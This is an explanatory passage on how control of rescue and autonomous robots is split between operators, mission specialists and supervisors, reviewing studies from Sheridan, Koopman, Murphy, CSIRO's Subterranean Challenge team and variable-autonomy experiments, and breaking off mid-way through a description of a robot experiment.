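# Dividing control of a robot between the person who operates it and the person who decides what it should do

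## The two roles, and what taking over a robot means

Many robots need more than one person to run them. One person steers the robot or watches it from moment to moment, and another decides what it is for, where it goes and whether it may act. Rescue teams, space agencies, taxi companies and armies all divide the work roughly this way. The division determines what each person has to see and know. It also makes it harder to assign responsibility when the robot does harm, because the harm may result from the actions of two people and a lot of software.

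In a hypothetical case, a fire service sends a small wheeled robot into an office building after a gas explosion. A woman outside holds the joystick and watches the picture from the robot's camera. She has to get the robot over the rubble and through the doorways without tipping it over. A structural engineer stands next to her and never touches the joystick. He has the floor plan, knows which columns carry the weight, and says the room at the end of the second corridor is the one worth looking at.

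The woman is the robot's real-time operator, the person who moves it or watches it continuously, ready to intervene. The engineer is its strategic decision-maker, who sets its goal and limits and decides whether it may act, but doesn't steer it. They depend on each other because she could drive perfectly into a room that doesn't matter, or he could choose one the robot can't reach.

### Three levels of decision

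The terms for what each of them decides come from research on car driving. The Dutch psychologist John Michon split driving into three levels, an idea that *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces to his inaugural lecture of 1971. In his 1985 version, as summarised in *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006), operational processes work the controls to keep the car stable, tactical processes keep it safe among other vehicles, and strategic processes cover higher-level thinking, such as choosing a route. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) puts strategic decisions on a scale of minutes or hours, tactical ones (a turn, a lane change, a stop) on a scale of seconds, and steering and pedal work on a scale of hundreds of milliseconds.

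In the office building, the engineer makes the strategic decisions of whether to send the robot in, which room to inspect and when to give up. The operator makes the tactical decisions, such as whether to pass a fallen cabinet on the left or the right, and the operational ones, such as how far to push the joystick in the next half second. The engineer may well interrupt her at the tactical level ("not under that beam"). The two are most likely to argue at that level, since each knows something about the beam that the other doesn't.

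A person or a machine can make the decisions at each level. A person driving alone to work makes them at all three. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes the usual plan for a self-driving car, in which the user handles the strategic tasks and the machine handles the tactical and operational ones. A car that reroutes itself around a traffic jam has taken over part of the strategic level too. The machine itself is layered in the same way. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a route planner passes its plan to a behaviour planner, which sets manoeuvres for a trajectory planner, which gives the controller a path to follow. SAE J3016, the main engineering standard for driving automation, groups a vehicle's functions under the same three names, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous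 vehicles* (2026) explains.

A lower-level decision can take more thought than a higher-level one. Jens Rasmussen, who studied skilled operators, distinguished behaviour that runs on practised skill, behaviour that follows a rule, and behaviour that someone has to reason out from knowledge. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* cites a suggestion by Hale and colleagues that this scale is more or less independent of the level of the decision. Choosing the next room can therefore be routine for the strategic person, while the operator has to think hard about getting one wheel over a door sill.

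### Teleoperation and supervisory control

The two people in the example also relate to the machine differently. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan defines teleoperation as extending a person's sensing and manipulation to a distant place. The first refined machines of this kind, soon after 1945, let workers handle radioactive material in a sealed cell through mechanical linkages. In supervisory control, the person instead gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders. The machine carries them out with its own sensors and computer, and reports what it has done and where it had difficulty. Sheridan takes the term "supervisory control" from the way a boss directs and monitors a subordinate, and adds that the subordinate, human or machine, need not be far away.

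The operator works in a continuous control loop, while the engineer makes occasional decisions. At the joystick, the operator sees the robot drift left, corrects it, and keeps correcting as she sees the effect. If she looks away, nobody is steering. The engineer can choose a room and then study his floor plan for five minutes. If the robot can drive itself to the room, the control loop runs on board without either of them.

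Latency, the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the person, or between a command and its effect, disrupts continuous control far more than occasional decisions. An operator watching a delayed picture corrects an error she has already corrected, so she overshoots. Operators facing this delay tend to make a small move, wait for the result, and move again. Sheridan notes that delayed force feedback is worse still, because a push that arrives late in the steering hand makes the whole system unstable. Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013) report in *Space Telerobotics* that direct teleoperation with force feedback and live high-resolution stereo video works only with a delay of at most 25 milliseconds and a link of at least 3 megabits per second. A signal to Mars and back takes up to tens of minutes, so supervisory control is the only practical method there. Delay slows a supervisor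 too, but only in assigning tasks and learning their results.

Supervision has advantages even when the link is perfect. Sheridan points out that if a gripper starts to lose its hold, the machine can tighten it sooner than a distant person can react.

Fong and colleagues treat manual control and supervisory control as the ends of a sliding scale. Between these ends, a person and a computer can share a task by working on it at the same time, as when the computer holds the speed while the person steers. They can also trade the task, with each taking all of it in turn. A manual takeover is a trade in which a person assumes direct control of a robot that was acting on its own.

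### Six jobs around one machine

A working robot involves more people than its operator and strategic decision-maker. Phil Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* sorts the human work into six roles. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, drew up the list in 2026 with robotaxis in mind, but he means it to cover physical AI systems generally.

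- The operator runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering.
- The supervisor watches the automation all the time and steps in when it is about to go wrong.
- The decider answers a particular question, or approves a plan, when the machine asks.
- The incident responder deals with a situation for which the machine has no answer, such as the aftermath of a collision.
- The person on standby stays alert and ready to step into one of the other roles in time.
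- The maintainer charges, cleans, diagnoses and repairs the machine.

Each job can be done on site or remotely. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Yoshida, a journalist who works with Koopman, therefore counts each job twice, for a total of twelve.

The most useful thing in the scheme is the test that divides the supervisor from the decider. If the person has to notice the problem, the job is supervision. If the machine has to notice it and ask, the person is a decider. (A decider's question is a definite one, such as whether an object on the road is safe to drive over. Once the question becomes "what do I do now?", Koopman calls the work incident response.)

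Suppose the robot in the office building can drive itself along a corridor. If the woman outside must spot a sagging ceiling before the robot gets there, she is supervising, and she can't look away from the screen to answer the radio. If the robot halts and sends her a picture whenever it meets something it can't classify, she can do other work in the meantime, perhaps with three other robots. This arrangement depends on the robot detecting its own difficulty. A robot that mistakes a sheet of glass for an open doorway won't call for help. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) puts detection first in its list of requirements for remote help. The machine must detect the unusual case and reduce the risk, then call for help over a reliable link. A skilled person must be free to answer, must understand the situation, and must have the authority to act or to pass the matter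 to someone who has.

The real-time operator, as defined above, covers Koopman's operator and his supervisor. His supervisor is busier than Sheridan's, who may check on the machine only once a day. The strategic decision-maker has no clear place among the six. Koopman's decider responds to questions that come up once the robot is under way, many of them tactical, whereas the engineer chose the room before any questions had come up. The nearest official counterpart is probably the dispatcher in China's national vocabulary for automated driving. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, this person activates a driverless vehicle and specifies the destination if the system has not planned a route.

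Koopman proposes this scheme in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* as a possible starting point for a future SAE standard. Existing rules divide the roles differently, so one can infer little from a job title about who does what. According to the glossary, SAE J3016 allows a person only one user role at a time, whereas Koopman allows several. In Florida and Texas, the law makes the engaged driving system itself the "operator".

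Koopman argues that every role carries a safety duty, including the decider's, while robotaxi companies hold that their remote assistants have none. He reasons that if the person's answer changes what the machine does, that person had a part in the result, and if it changes nothing, there was no reason to ask. That seems right, but it establishes only that the decider is involved, not how much blame a wrong answer deserves. Koopman thinks it unjust to scapegoat people whose working arrangements made a mistake inevitable.

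### Stop, veto, instruction, takeover

People speak loosely of a human "intervening", and the word hides four different acts.

To stop the robot, a person only needs to know soon enough that something is wrong. Koopman's remote supervisor may have a replica steering wheel and brake pedal, or only a big red button. The equipment makes the job very different, because a supervisor with only the button can't move the robot from where it stopped. That means a few minutes' delay in an empty corridor, but under a cracking ceiling the robot may be lost.

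A veto blocks one particular action, and without it the robot goes ahead. To use it, the person must see the plan beforehand and have time to judge it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate, because nothing happens without it, and a veto a switch, because it can redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. They argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two, although a well-known scale of automation that Sheridan helped to devise puts them on neighbouring steps, levels 5 and 6, as though a veto window only added a little more automation. If the radio link breaks, a robot that needs approval to go through a door waits outside, while one subject only to a veto goes in.

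A person who gives an instruction decides what the robot should do next and leaves the movement to the machine. They have to understand the situation well enough to choose between options, but don't need to know how the wheels are gripping, and they can take a few minutes to decide if the robot can wait safely. Instructions also include standing limits, such as an engineer ruling out the upper floors before the robot sets off. The engineer is then controlling the robot without watching it. Baum and Laux count this as a form of control in its own right, provided the engineer can revise the limit after seeing how the robot behaves. They class a choice that nobody can revisit as design.

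A manual takeover is the most demanding kind for the person, who now has to do the second-by-second steering. That requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It also requires suitable controls, practice with them, and a link fast enough for a control loop. Someone who was looking elsewhere has to build this awareness from nothing, possibly while the robot is still moving. If a robot arm copies the position of a hand-held control, the two positions stop matching while the computer is in control, and somebody has to realign them before the person can safely take over.

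One person can have several of these powers over a single machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only after the human confirms, picks its own route unless the human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any human could intervene. The person can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance. The claim that "a human is in control" of this car is true for the lane changes, half true for the route, and nearly false for the braking.

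### What a takeover is for, and four questions

People take over robots for several reasons. One is to prevent harm when the robot is about to hit something or someone. Another is to free a robot that is stuck, which may be neither dangerous nor urgent. A person may also take over to do a job the robot can't do. Sheridan observes that many tasks are too unpredictable to program, or come up too rarely to justify a special device. Finally, a person may take over to record how a human does the task, so that the robot's software can later learn from the recording. One takeover can serve several of these purposes, and the operator may not know about all of them. For example, an operator might back a robot out of a collapsed doorway to free it, without knowing that the manufacturer wants the recording for training.

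Any such arrangement can be described by answering four questions: who sets the robot's goal, who moves it, who can stop it or take it over and for what purpose, and who answers for the result. In the office building, the engineer sets the goal, and the woman at the joystick moves the robot and can halt it by letting go. The fourth question, which philosophers and lawyers discuss under the name "meaningful human control", is harder even here. If the robot knocks away a prop and the ceiling falls on a survivor, it is hard to say who is responsible, because the woman was steering, the engineer had chosen the room, and neither may have been able to see the prop.

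## Rescue robots with a pilot and a mission specialist

Rescue crews call the two people who share control of a robot the pilot and the mission specialist. The pilot moves the robot in real time and keeps it from falling, snagging or hitting something. The mission specialist watches the camera picture for victims or damage and tells the pilot where to go. "Pilot" is a drone term, and people who study ground robots mostly write "operator", but the division of work is the same.

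The mission specialist's role is only partly strategic. An incident commander has usually chosen the building or street before the crew unpacks its robot, and the specialist decides what to look at there and when the crew has seen enough. The engineer with the floor plan could ignore the robot for five minutes, but the specialist has to watch continuously because even a brief lapse may mean missing a hand in the rubble.

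Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, works with the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, which helped respond to 30 disasters between 2001 and 2018. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, she divides the demands on a crew into the task itself, the effort of understanding a distant place through a machine, and the effort of working with other people. The second demand is high in a disaster because the camera may sit just above the floor of a room that is no longer recognizable. Murphy expects more errors when the total demand exceeds a person's capacity.

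On this account, a second crew member takes over some of the looking from the pilot, but the crew then has to talk more. Splitting the job helps only if the extra talking takes less attention than the split saves.

Crews also have little time. Murphy told the trade magazine UST Media that a robot has to be running in about 20 minutes, or its crew won't get invited to the next disaster. When robots searched the World Trade Center rubble in 2001, a drop lasted six or seven minutes on average.

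### One search, step by step

A crew might lower a small tracked robot on a cable into a gap under a collapsed apartment block. The pilot would hold the control unit. The mission specialist, a firefighter with years of search experience, would stand beside him where she could see the screen.

The mission specialist starts by giving the pilot the plan. Neighbours say a family lived on the left side, so she wants him to follow the left wall and stop at every opening. He checks the lights and tracks and says the robot is ready.

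When the robot reaches the bottom, the screen shows grey dust and the edge of a slab. The pilot says the robot is upright, but he isn't sure which way it is facing. The mission specialist asks him to pan the camera slowly before he drives anywhere, and halfway round she recognises the corner of a kitchen counter. "That's the kitchen, so we're one room further in than we thought," she says, and the pilot now knows where the left wall is.

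A minute into the drive, the pilot says, "I'm caught on something." The mission specialist stops asking for views until he frees the robot. Then she sees a patch of blue at the edge of the picture and says, "Stop. Back half a metre and turn right." He tells her he can back up but can't turn, because the slab is too close on that side, and offers to tilt the camera instead. She agrees, and they see that the patch is a sleeve.

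She asks him to hold still while they listen. Then she reports a possible victim to the commander, with a rough depth based on the length of cable they have let out, and the commander decides whether to dig.

The specialist directed the whole search without touching the controls, and the pilot refused one of her instructions. He was right to, because although the specialist should have more say over what is worth seeing, the pilot is the better judge of what the robot can survive. A crew that hasn't agreed on this division beforehand will have to settle it while the robot is under the slab.

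### What crews talk about

In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues describe studying conversations like this one by filming robot crews at rescue exercises with two to four cameras. One camera records the robot's view and another the operator's face. Trained raters then watch the recordings side by side and code every statement for who speaks to whom, topic, grammatical form and purpose. The researchers adapted the coding scheme from one that the US aviation authority uses for talk between air traffic controllers.

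In this scheme, "I'm caught on something" is a comment about the robot's state, and its purpose is to report. "Back half a metre" is an instruction about navigation. The researchers call the remark about the kitchen information synthesis, because it connects the picture on the screen with something the speaker already knew. In their view, a crew builds situation awareness by talking about the robot's state, position and surroundings and by making such connections. The crew draws on that awareness when talking about navigation and search strategy.

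Burke's study of a 16-hour rescue drill applied this kind of analysis to five operators. Their runs with the robot averaged less than 15 minutes. Operators with high situation awareness talked to their teammates more about search strategy and the robot's location. They also gave more instructions and reported more about the surroundings, the robot and what they had learned.

Five people is a very small sample. It is also unclear whether talking improves awareness or awareness leads to more talking, because someone who knows where the robot is will have more to say about it. The raters look for signs of awareness in what an operator says, so the coding itself may create some of the link between talk and awareness.

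In a study of 28 operators, Burke and colleagues report that those who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the task had higher awareness ratings and found the victim more often. This study is more persuasive because finding the victim doesn't depend on anyone's rating of the talk. They also report that, across their field studies, operators spent most of their time gaining or keeping situation awareness. If driving is the smaller part of an operator's job, it makes sense to give some of the rest to a second person.

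### One operator or two

Murphy writes that two responders using one robot to find a victim are "nine times better" than a single responder, a figure that is often repeated. She cites a 2004 conference paper she wrote with Burke, subtitled *Two heads are better than one*. She gives no sample size and doesn't say whether "better" means a higher chance of finding a victim, more victims found or a faster search.

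The figure may come from the study of 28 operators. Burke and colleagues say that study compared operators who talked more with their teammates to operators who talked less, and they mention no group of people searching alone. If the figure does come from this study, it would measure the gap between good and poor teamwork, and a fire chief could not use it to decide whether to send one person or two. Until someone shows that the figure comes from comparing single operators with pairs, it is better left out of staffing decisions.

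In *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues compared single operators with pairs. Twenty-four University of Toronto students used a simulator of a vehicle that locates chemical, radioactive and explosive hazards before people go in. Eight worked alone and sixteen worked in pairs.

A student working alone drove the robot with the arrow keys of a laptop, which showed the view from the forward camera, and used a mouse to run the sensors and mark the map on a second monitor. In the pairs, the driver used the arrow keys, while the sensor operator used the mouse and told the driver where to go, as a mission specialist would. After 15 minutes of training and a practice run, everyone did two missions, one to find a single gas source in a network of tunnels and one to find three radiation sources in a school full of obstacles.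 The experimenters varied the order of the missions.

The pairs finished both missions sooner, in the tunnels (t(14) = −2.75, p = .02) and in the school (t(14) = −3.43, p = .004). The differences were about 1.4 standard deviations for the tunnels and 1.7 for the school, calculated by multiplying the size of t by √(1/8 + 1/8), or one half, because each group had eight missions. These differences are large, but samples this small give only rough estimates.

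The pairs did no better on any other measure directly related to the mission. They hit obstacles about as often as the single operators and made about as many errors in following their instructions. Matheson and colleagues suggest that people may slow down until they can drive safely, in which case any help would let them drive faster. That seems likely, since the experimenters had asked everyone to avoid collisions.

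The students in pairs also did not report a lower workload. On the questionnaire, the two groups gave similar answers about mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The clearest sign of what the second person contributed is that, in the school, students working alone shifted their gaze between the two monitors about twice as often as both members of a pair combined.

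The students in pairs also rated the system as easier to use. Matheson and colleagues infer that more training might let a single operator catch up, and they propose to test this. This concern is reasonable, because 15 minutes is very little practice and a professional might switch between the monitors more easily. The researchers cite an earlier simulation by Glynn and Henning in which pairs were faster and did less collision damage, but that task involved only steering. The two experiments support the modest claim that a second person makes a novice crew faster.

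### A camera for the specialist

A mission specialist who can only talk to the pilot has to ask even to look slightly higher, then wait for the pilot to carry out the request. She also has to read a display designed for the pilot. On one small drone that rescue researchers used, the shared display showed battery voltage, flight time and distance from home, which matter to the pilot but hardly at all to a specialist looking for a leak.

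Peschel (2012), in *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave the mission specialist a separate screen. His iPad app showed the view from the drone's camera and let the specialist control the camera while the pilot flew the aircraft. He tested it in two field studies with 26 emergency responders, all experts in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents and none with experience of small drones. In 52 trials, two per person, they had to survey a staged derailment of a chemical train at a Texas training site and photograph what they found.

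In the first study, the responders took more pictures and felt more capable when they looked at a passive display and told the pilot what they wanted than when they used the new tablet screen. Their stress levels were similar under both arrangements. Peschel recommended more visual feedback on the tablet and less delay in the drone's response.

In the second study, most of the responders preferred to control the camera. When they could do so and also talk to the pilot, a majority reported more confidence and comfort, and thought that they and the team had done their best work. Peschel concludes that untrained responders should have their own interface. These results are self-reported, and a confident specialist can still be wrong in an emergency. The preference also depended on how much command experience the responders had and how responsible they felt for the robot.

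Separate controls create conflicts that spoken directions avoid. If the specialist tilts the camera down to read a label on a tank while the pilot is using the picture to judge his distance from a wall, he loses his view ahead. If he turns the aircraft while she is zoomed in, the label slides out of her picture. The design has to settle whose camera commands take priority and give the pilot a view that the specialist can't take away. The two still have to talk, since each needs to know what the other is about to do. The arrangement that did well in Peschel's second study combined camera control with conversation, so that result can't show how a specialist would do with camera control alone.

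A specialist with her own screen may not need to stand beside the pilot. Burke and Murphy (2007), in *RSVP*, studied 25 two-person rescue teams whose members shared the robot's view, some working side by side and others apart. Burke's dissertation, *RSVP* (2006), found no significant difference in teamwork or performance between the two arrangements. This is encouraging for a fire service whose only structural engineer is in another city, but differences between the test sites complicated the comparison, and a study of 25 teams could easily miss a moderate disadvantage of working apart.

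### How many people one drone needs

A rule of thumb credited to Murphy and Burke turns these roles into a crew size:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload here is a camera or other instrument that somebody has to watch. One drone with one camera therefore needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 people. They match the three roles in Peschel's model of a drone crew, which are the pilot, the mission specialist and a flight director, who oversees the operation as a whole. A second drone with its own camera brings the total to five. (The crews of armed military drones also separate flying from watching the sensors, for other purposes.)

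The rule makes planners count the work of looking as well as the work of flying, but it is only a rule of thumb. It does not account for how hard the flying is, how much of it the software does or how long the crew has been awake. It also adds a full person for a second camera, even though the specialist may rarely look at it.

Crews in the field don't closely follow the division between pilot and mission specialist. Murphy describes three squads that flew drones at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018. Two had a pilot, a visual observer and a data manager, and the third had only a pilot and an observer. The observer watches the aircraft and the sky around it, so even the three-person squads had no one with the title of mission specialist. This may be reasonable on a mapping flight, because the drone collects pictures for other people to examine later. Those people then do the specialist's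 work, but they can't ask the pilot to go back for another look.

### Errors in real disasters

Murphy attributes more than half of the failures in robot deployments to human error. Those errors can be quite ordinary, as at Kilauea. The crews there wore respirators against volcanic gas and worked close enough to the volcano for the noise to be deafening. On 17 and 18 May they worked for more than 24 hours.

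On the night of 16 May one squad had to fly a routine mapping mission three times because the drone didn't record its pictures correctly on the first two flights. No one found the cause, but the squad succeeded on the third flight by checking every step more slowly. The next day a drone hovered instead of climbing and taking pictures, until the pilot discovered an altitude limit left in the settings from a flight on the mainland.

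Murphy blames lack of sleep, since nothing else had changed. Her guess is sensible, but she had no rested crew for comparison, and she allows that the first problem could have been a software fault. Adding people offers limited protection against this kind of error if they have all been awake for the same 24 hours.

Extra people can even do harm. At Hurricane Harvey in 2017, experts and decision-makers looked over the operators' shoulders. Murphy recommends the airline practice of a "sterile cockpit", with no unnecessary conversation and nobody close to the pilot who doesn't need to be there. Under this rule, the mission specialist would stay beside the pilot and curious officials would keep away.

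The most detailed count of human errors comes from Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, examined the logs of 34 drone missions flown over four days and found 51. Only three missions had none. Human error didn't directly cause any aircraft to fail. Four missions failed to deliver their data, and in 27 others the errors delayed or degraded it.

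Most of the errors had little to do with flying. Murphy and colleagues classify 35 of them as failures to follow a procedure and 16 as failures of skill in configuring or controlling the drone. On 27 missions, squads handed in files with the wrong names. One squad surveyed an area that nobody had asked for. Another forgot to switch on the recording and, when it checked its data after the flight, did not notice that it had recorded nothing.

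The misnamed files delayed the people who had to make decisions. At Ian, an incident commander asked for pictures of certain places, and a task force leader turned the requests into missions. The pilots flew them competently, but the squads returned in the late afternoon and all the files arrived at about the same time. Two of the authors, who were managing the data, had to match each file to its mission and rename it by hand, so the pictures reached the command post late for its evening planning.

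More training may not fix this. Every squad had trained or deployed under the same procedures within the previous year, and each mission came with a slip of paper showing the required format. The authors think the squads slipped back into the habits of their home agencies. They can't tell from their logs why any particular error happened. The tired pilots didn't welcome questions, and they complained to the task force leader that the data managers were wasting their time.

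### Would better automation remove the second person?

If the robot could drive itself, the pilot would have little to do, and the mission specialist could run the search alone. *I call shotgun!* (2004) describes an experiment that supports this idea. Novices used a search robot that could either assist a human driver or do the driving with human help. They did better when the robot drove, and best when they concentrated on the search, as a mission specialist would, and gave the robot only occasional directions.

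Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, reports that people steered every robot at the World Trade Center remotely because the site was more complex than expected, the sensors were too limited, and rescue workers had to be willing to accept the machines. The first two reasons are weaker now than they were in 2001.

Murphy also argues, more generally, that no advance in autonomy would remove the human from many rescue missions, because their purpose is to let a person look around a distant place in real time. This is right, but it shows only that these missions need at least one person, so the case for two needs a separate argument.

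Peschel concluded that the responders in his study needed a separate pilot, whether or not they controlled the camera, to help them and to explain what the drone was doing. But these responders had never used such drones, and a specialist with months of training might not need the explanations.

The Hurricane Ian logs record 20 missions flown by software and 17 flown by people, with three missions counted under both. The automatic flights had 4 errors of skill and the manual ones 12, as one would expect when software does the steering. But the automatic flights had 22 errors of procedure, against 13 for the manual ones, so the totals were almost equal, at 26 and 25. The comparison isn't clean, because the automatic flights were mapping jobs and came mostly on the later days, when the pilots were more tired.

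It also created the new job of noticing when the software has failed and knowing what to do next. On three missions, a bug in the automatic flight software left the squad with no usable data. Murphy and colleagues harshly count these as human errors, because the squad could have flown again with a different program.

A specialist working alone would be badly placed to notice another aircraft, because her eyes would be on the pictures of the ground. At Hurricane Michael in 2018, two squads marked out overlapping areas for their drones to map, and by coincidence both drones were in the overlap at the same time and height. One squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its flight. Murphy could not tell whether the other squad ever knew.

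## Search robots that can work alone under one supervisor

If robots can explore without a driver, one supervisor can decide where the whole team searches and, for a minute or two at a time, take the controls of a robot that gets into trouble. This takes fewer people than assigning a pilot and a mission specialist to every robot, but the supervisor has to divide their attention between directing the search and driving.

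Team CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, had one person supervise robots that could work alone in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in tunnels, caves and other underground spaces. Each team sent robots into an unfamiliar course to find objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each report that named an object correctly and gave its position to within five metres. The Australian team tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break.

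### Setting areas, reading reports, driving

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a team whose supervisor sits at a base station in front of a map that grows as the robots explore. The supervisor can mark a region as a priority, which makes the robots favour it. The supervisor can also create a task, such as going to a certain point, without choosing a robot for it. The robots' software then chooses the one that is best placed and equipped. Because the robots exchange maps, one can explore a side tunnel that another has left unfinished. The team calls this directed autonomy and found it the most effective way to compete.

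The supervisor also reviews the robots' finds. Software on each robot looks for objects and sends likely ones to the base, each with a picture and a map position. Many are false alarms, because a detector strict enough to avoid them would miss real objects in an unfamiliar place. The final allowed only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so the supervisor had to check every find before deciding whether to submit it. This is similar to the mission specialist's job, but the supervisor judges pictures the software has selected and doesn't have to watch a live view throughout.

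Driving by hand is a last resort, which one of the team's operators said he used when a robot couldn't do something he needed. In four one-hour practice runs in natural caves, manual driving took less than nine minutes in total, or 3.6% of the time. The team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. The robots had detected 14 of those 16, and the operator found the other two by studying the map.

### The same course with and without a supervisor

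Those cave runs are four of the 16 missions that Robinson and colleagues analysed. The other 12 lasted half an hour each and made up an experiment at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane. Two expert operators took part, each of whom had done about 100 earlier runs. They usually had two tracked robots and one four-legged robot, with a second four-legged robot in two of the runs. Every course contained 16 objects.

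Each operator first searched a course with full freedom to direct or drive the robots. He then launched the robots on the same course and left them to explore by themselves. In these "full autonomy" runs, he still confirmed and submitted their finds.

| Six runs under each condition | Operator free to intervene | Robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
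| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to the first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at a find to scoring it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

The teams with an active operator found nine more objects and covered about 11% more ground, but this comparison combines the benefit of steering the robots with the benefit of correcting their reports. When the robots explored alone, the rules forbade the operator to correct a find that had the wrong name or position, even if the picture showed the mistake. In the other runs the operator could correct it, and one operator said he had scored at least one point by working out from the map where an object really was.

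The slower handling of reports is also hard to interpret. Directing robots leaves an operator less time to look at pictures, which probably explains some of the delay. However, the run with full control always came first, so by the second run the operator had already seen the same objects in the same places. Correcting positions also takes time, and nobody had asked the operators to hurry.

How much the operator helped depended on the course. In one pair of runs, the team with an active operator reached 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner. In another, the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without the operator's help. An operator was most useful at narrow gaps. In one autonomous run, a robot squeezed past a chair and then failed to generate any new tasks. The operator thought that driving it briefly by hand or setting a couple of waypoints (points on the map for the robot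 to head for) would have got it going again.

Intervening could also do damage. One operator recalled that on an earlier cave run, he and a colleague took over because they didn't trust the software, then rolled the robots over and broke hardware. Another admitted that a bad mood made him want to intervene more. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less often.

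### Knowing when to step in

We can learn little about a firefighter who is new to the system from two experts with 100 runs each. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested 27 people on a simulator of the same kind of tracked robot. They classed eleven as novices, eleven as intermediate and five as experienced.

Each participant watched the robot explore four tunnel maps. In every map the researchers had planned a failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel or on a slope. Participants could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint, which ended the run. They all watched the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could directly compare when they did so. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much of the map the robot would have covered.

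Novices stepped in earlier than the others, usually when the robot paused or came close to a wall. More experienced people waited to see whether it would free itself. After their interventions the robot covered more ground than it did after the novices', whose help left it no better off, statistically, than no help at all. The novices were nevertheless about as confident as the experts, at 7.0 and 6.8 on a ten-point scale, while the intermediate group rated itself at only 4.2. (Eight of the 27 gave no usable rating.)

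In one of the four maps, the robot did better alone than with human help. The mistake planned for that map came near the end of the mission, when the robot set off down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few people noticed. A supervisor can easily spot a robot stuck against a wall, but has to remember what the team has already searched to notice a wasted journey.

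These results are tentative. There were only five experts, and setting a single waypoint is a much smaller intervention than taking the joystick. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 runs as if each came from a different person, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. That would turn the supervisor into what Koopman calls a decider, at least for problems the robot can detect. It would not have helped with the wasted journey, because the robot's software had not detected a problem.

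### Who may trigger the switch

In the Brisbane runs, only the person could switch a robot between autonomous and manual driving, which engineers call human-initiative switching. Under mixed-initiative switching, the robot's software can also take control from the person or hand it back. The argument for this is that a person who badly needs relief may be too busy to switch the robot to autonomous driving.

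A group at the University of Birmingham tested both kinds, with one robot per person. They started with human-initiative switching in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016). Participants took a simulated robot through a small maze and back. In one stretch, the researchers added random noise to the robot's laser readings, which disrupted its autonomous navigation. In another, they interrupted the participant with ten cards, each showing two solid shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. They told participants to put the cards first and drive only if they could spare the attention.

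Each person completed the course with the joystick alone, with autonomous driving alone (clicking on destinations on a map), and with a button to switch between the two. The 23 people with usable data took 414 seconds on average when they could switch, 430 with the joystick alone and 484 with autonomous driving alone. They averaged 0.6 collisions when they could switch, about the same as with autonomous driving alone, compared with 2.4 with the joystick alone.

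Trained people can choose the right moment to switch control between themselves and the robot. But the experimenters impaired the person and the robot in different parts of the maze, so one of them could always drive well. In a collapsed building, dust may spoil the camera picture and the laser readings at the same time, and switching would then help much less.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, gave the software the power to switch as well. An idealised route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed and smooths the shortfall over time, so that a brief hesitation doesn't trigger a switch:

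E(now) = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × E(before)

In the first version, the software switched control when E passed 0.07 metres per second. A stationary robot has a shortfall of 0.1, the largest value the system uses, so E would rise from zero past the threshold on the 20th update. This version switched far too often in a pilot test, so the researchers replaced the sharp threshold with overlapping categories of small, medium and large error. They also added a rule against switching while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is then probably backing out of trouble.

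Sixteen of the earlier participants returned seven months later and drove the same maze with the new software. When both they and the software could switch, they took 374 seconds on average, compared with 418 when only they could, and reported a lower workload. Mixed initiative may not explain the improvement, because they had practised the maze before and the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. People also finished faster than before, in 392 seconds, when only the software could switch. This is better evidence that the software helped, though practice may explain some of that improvement too.

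In the second experiment, 12 volunteers drove a real robot to three search areas in a university building, where a toy meerkat stood for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one, and a sign for a hazard. On leaving each area, they had to mark what they had found and the robot's route on a paper floor plan. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and weak wifi in one office delayed both the commands and the picture.

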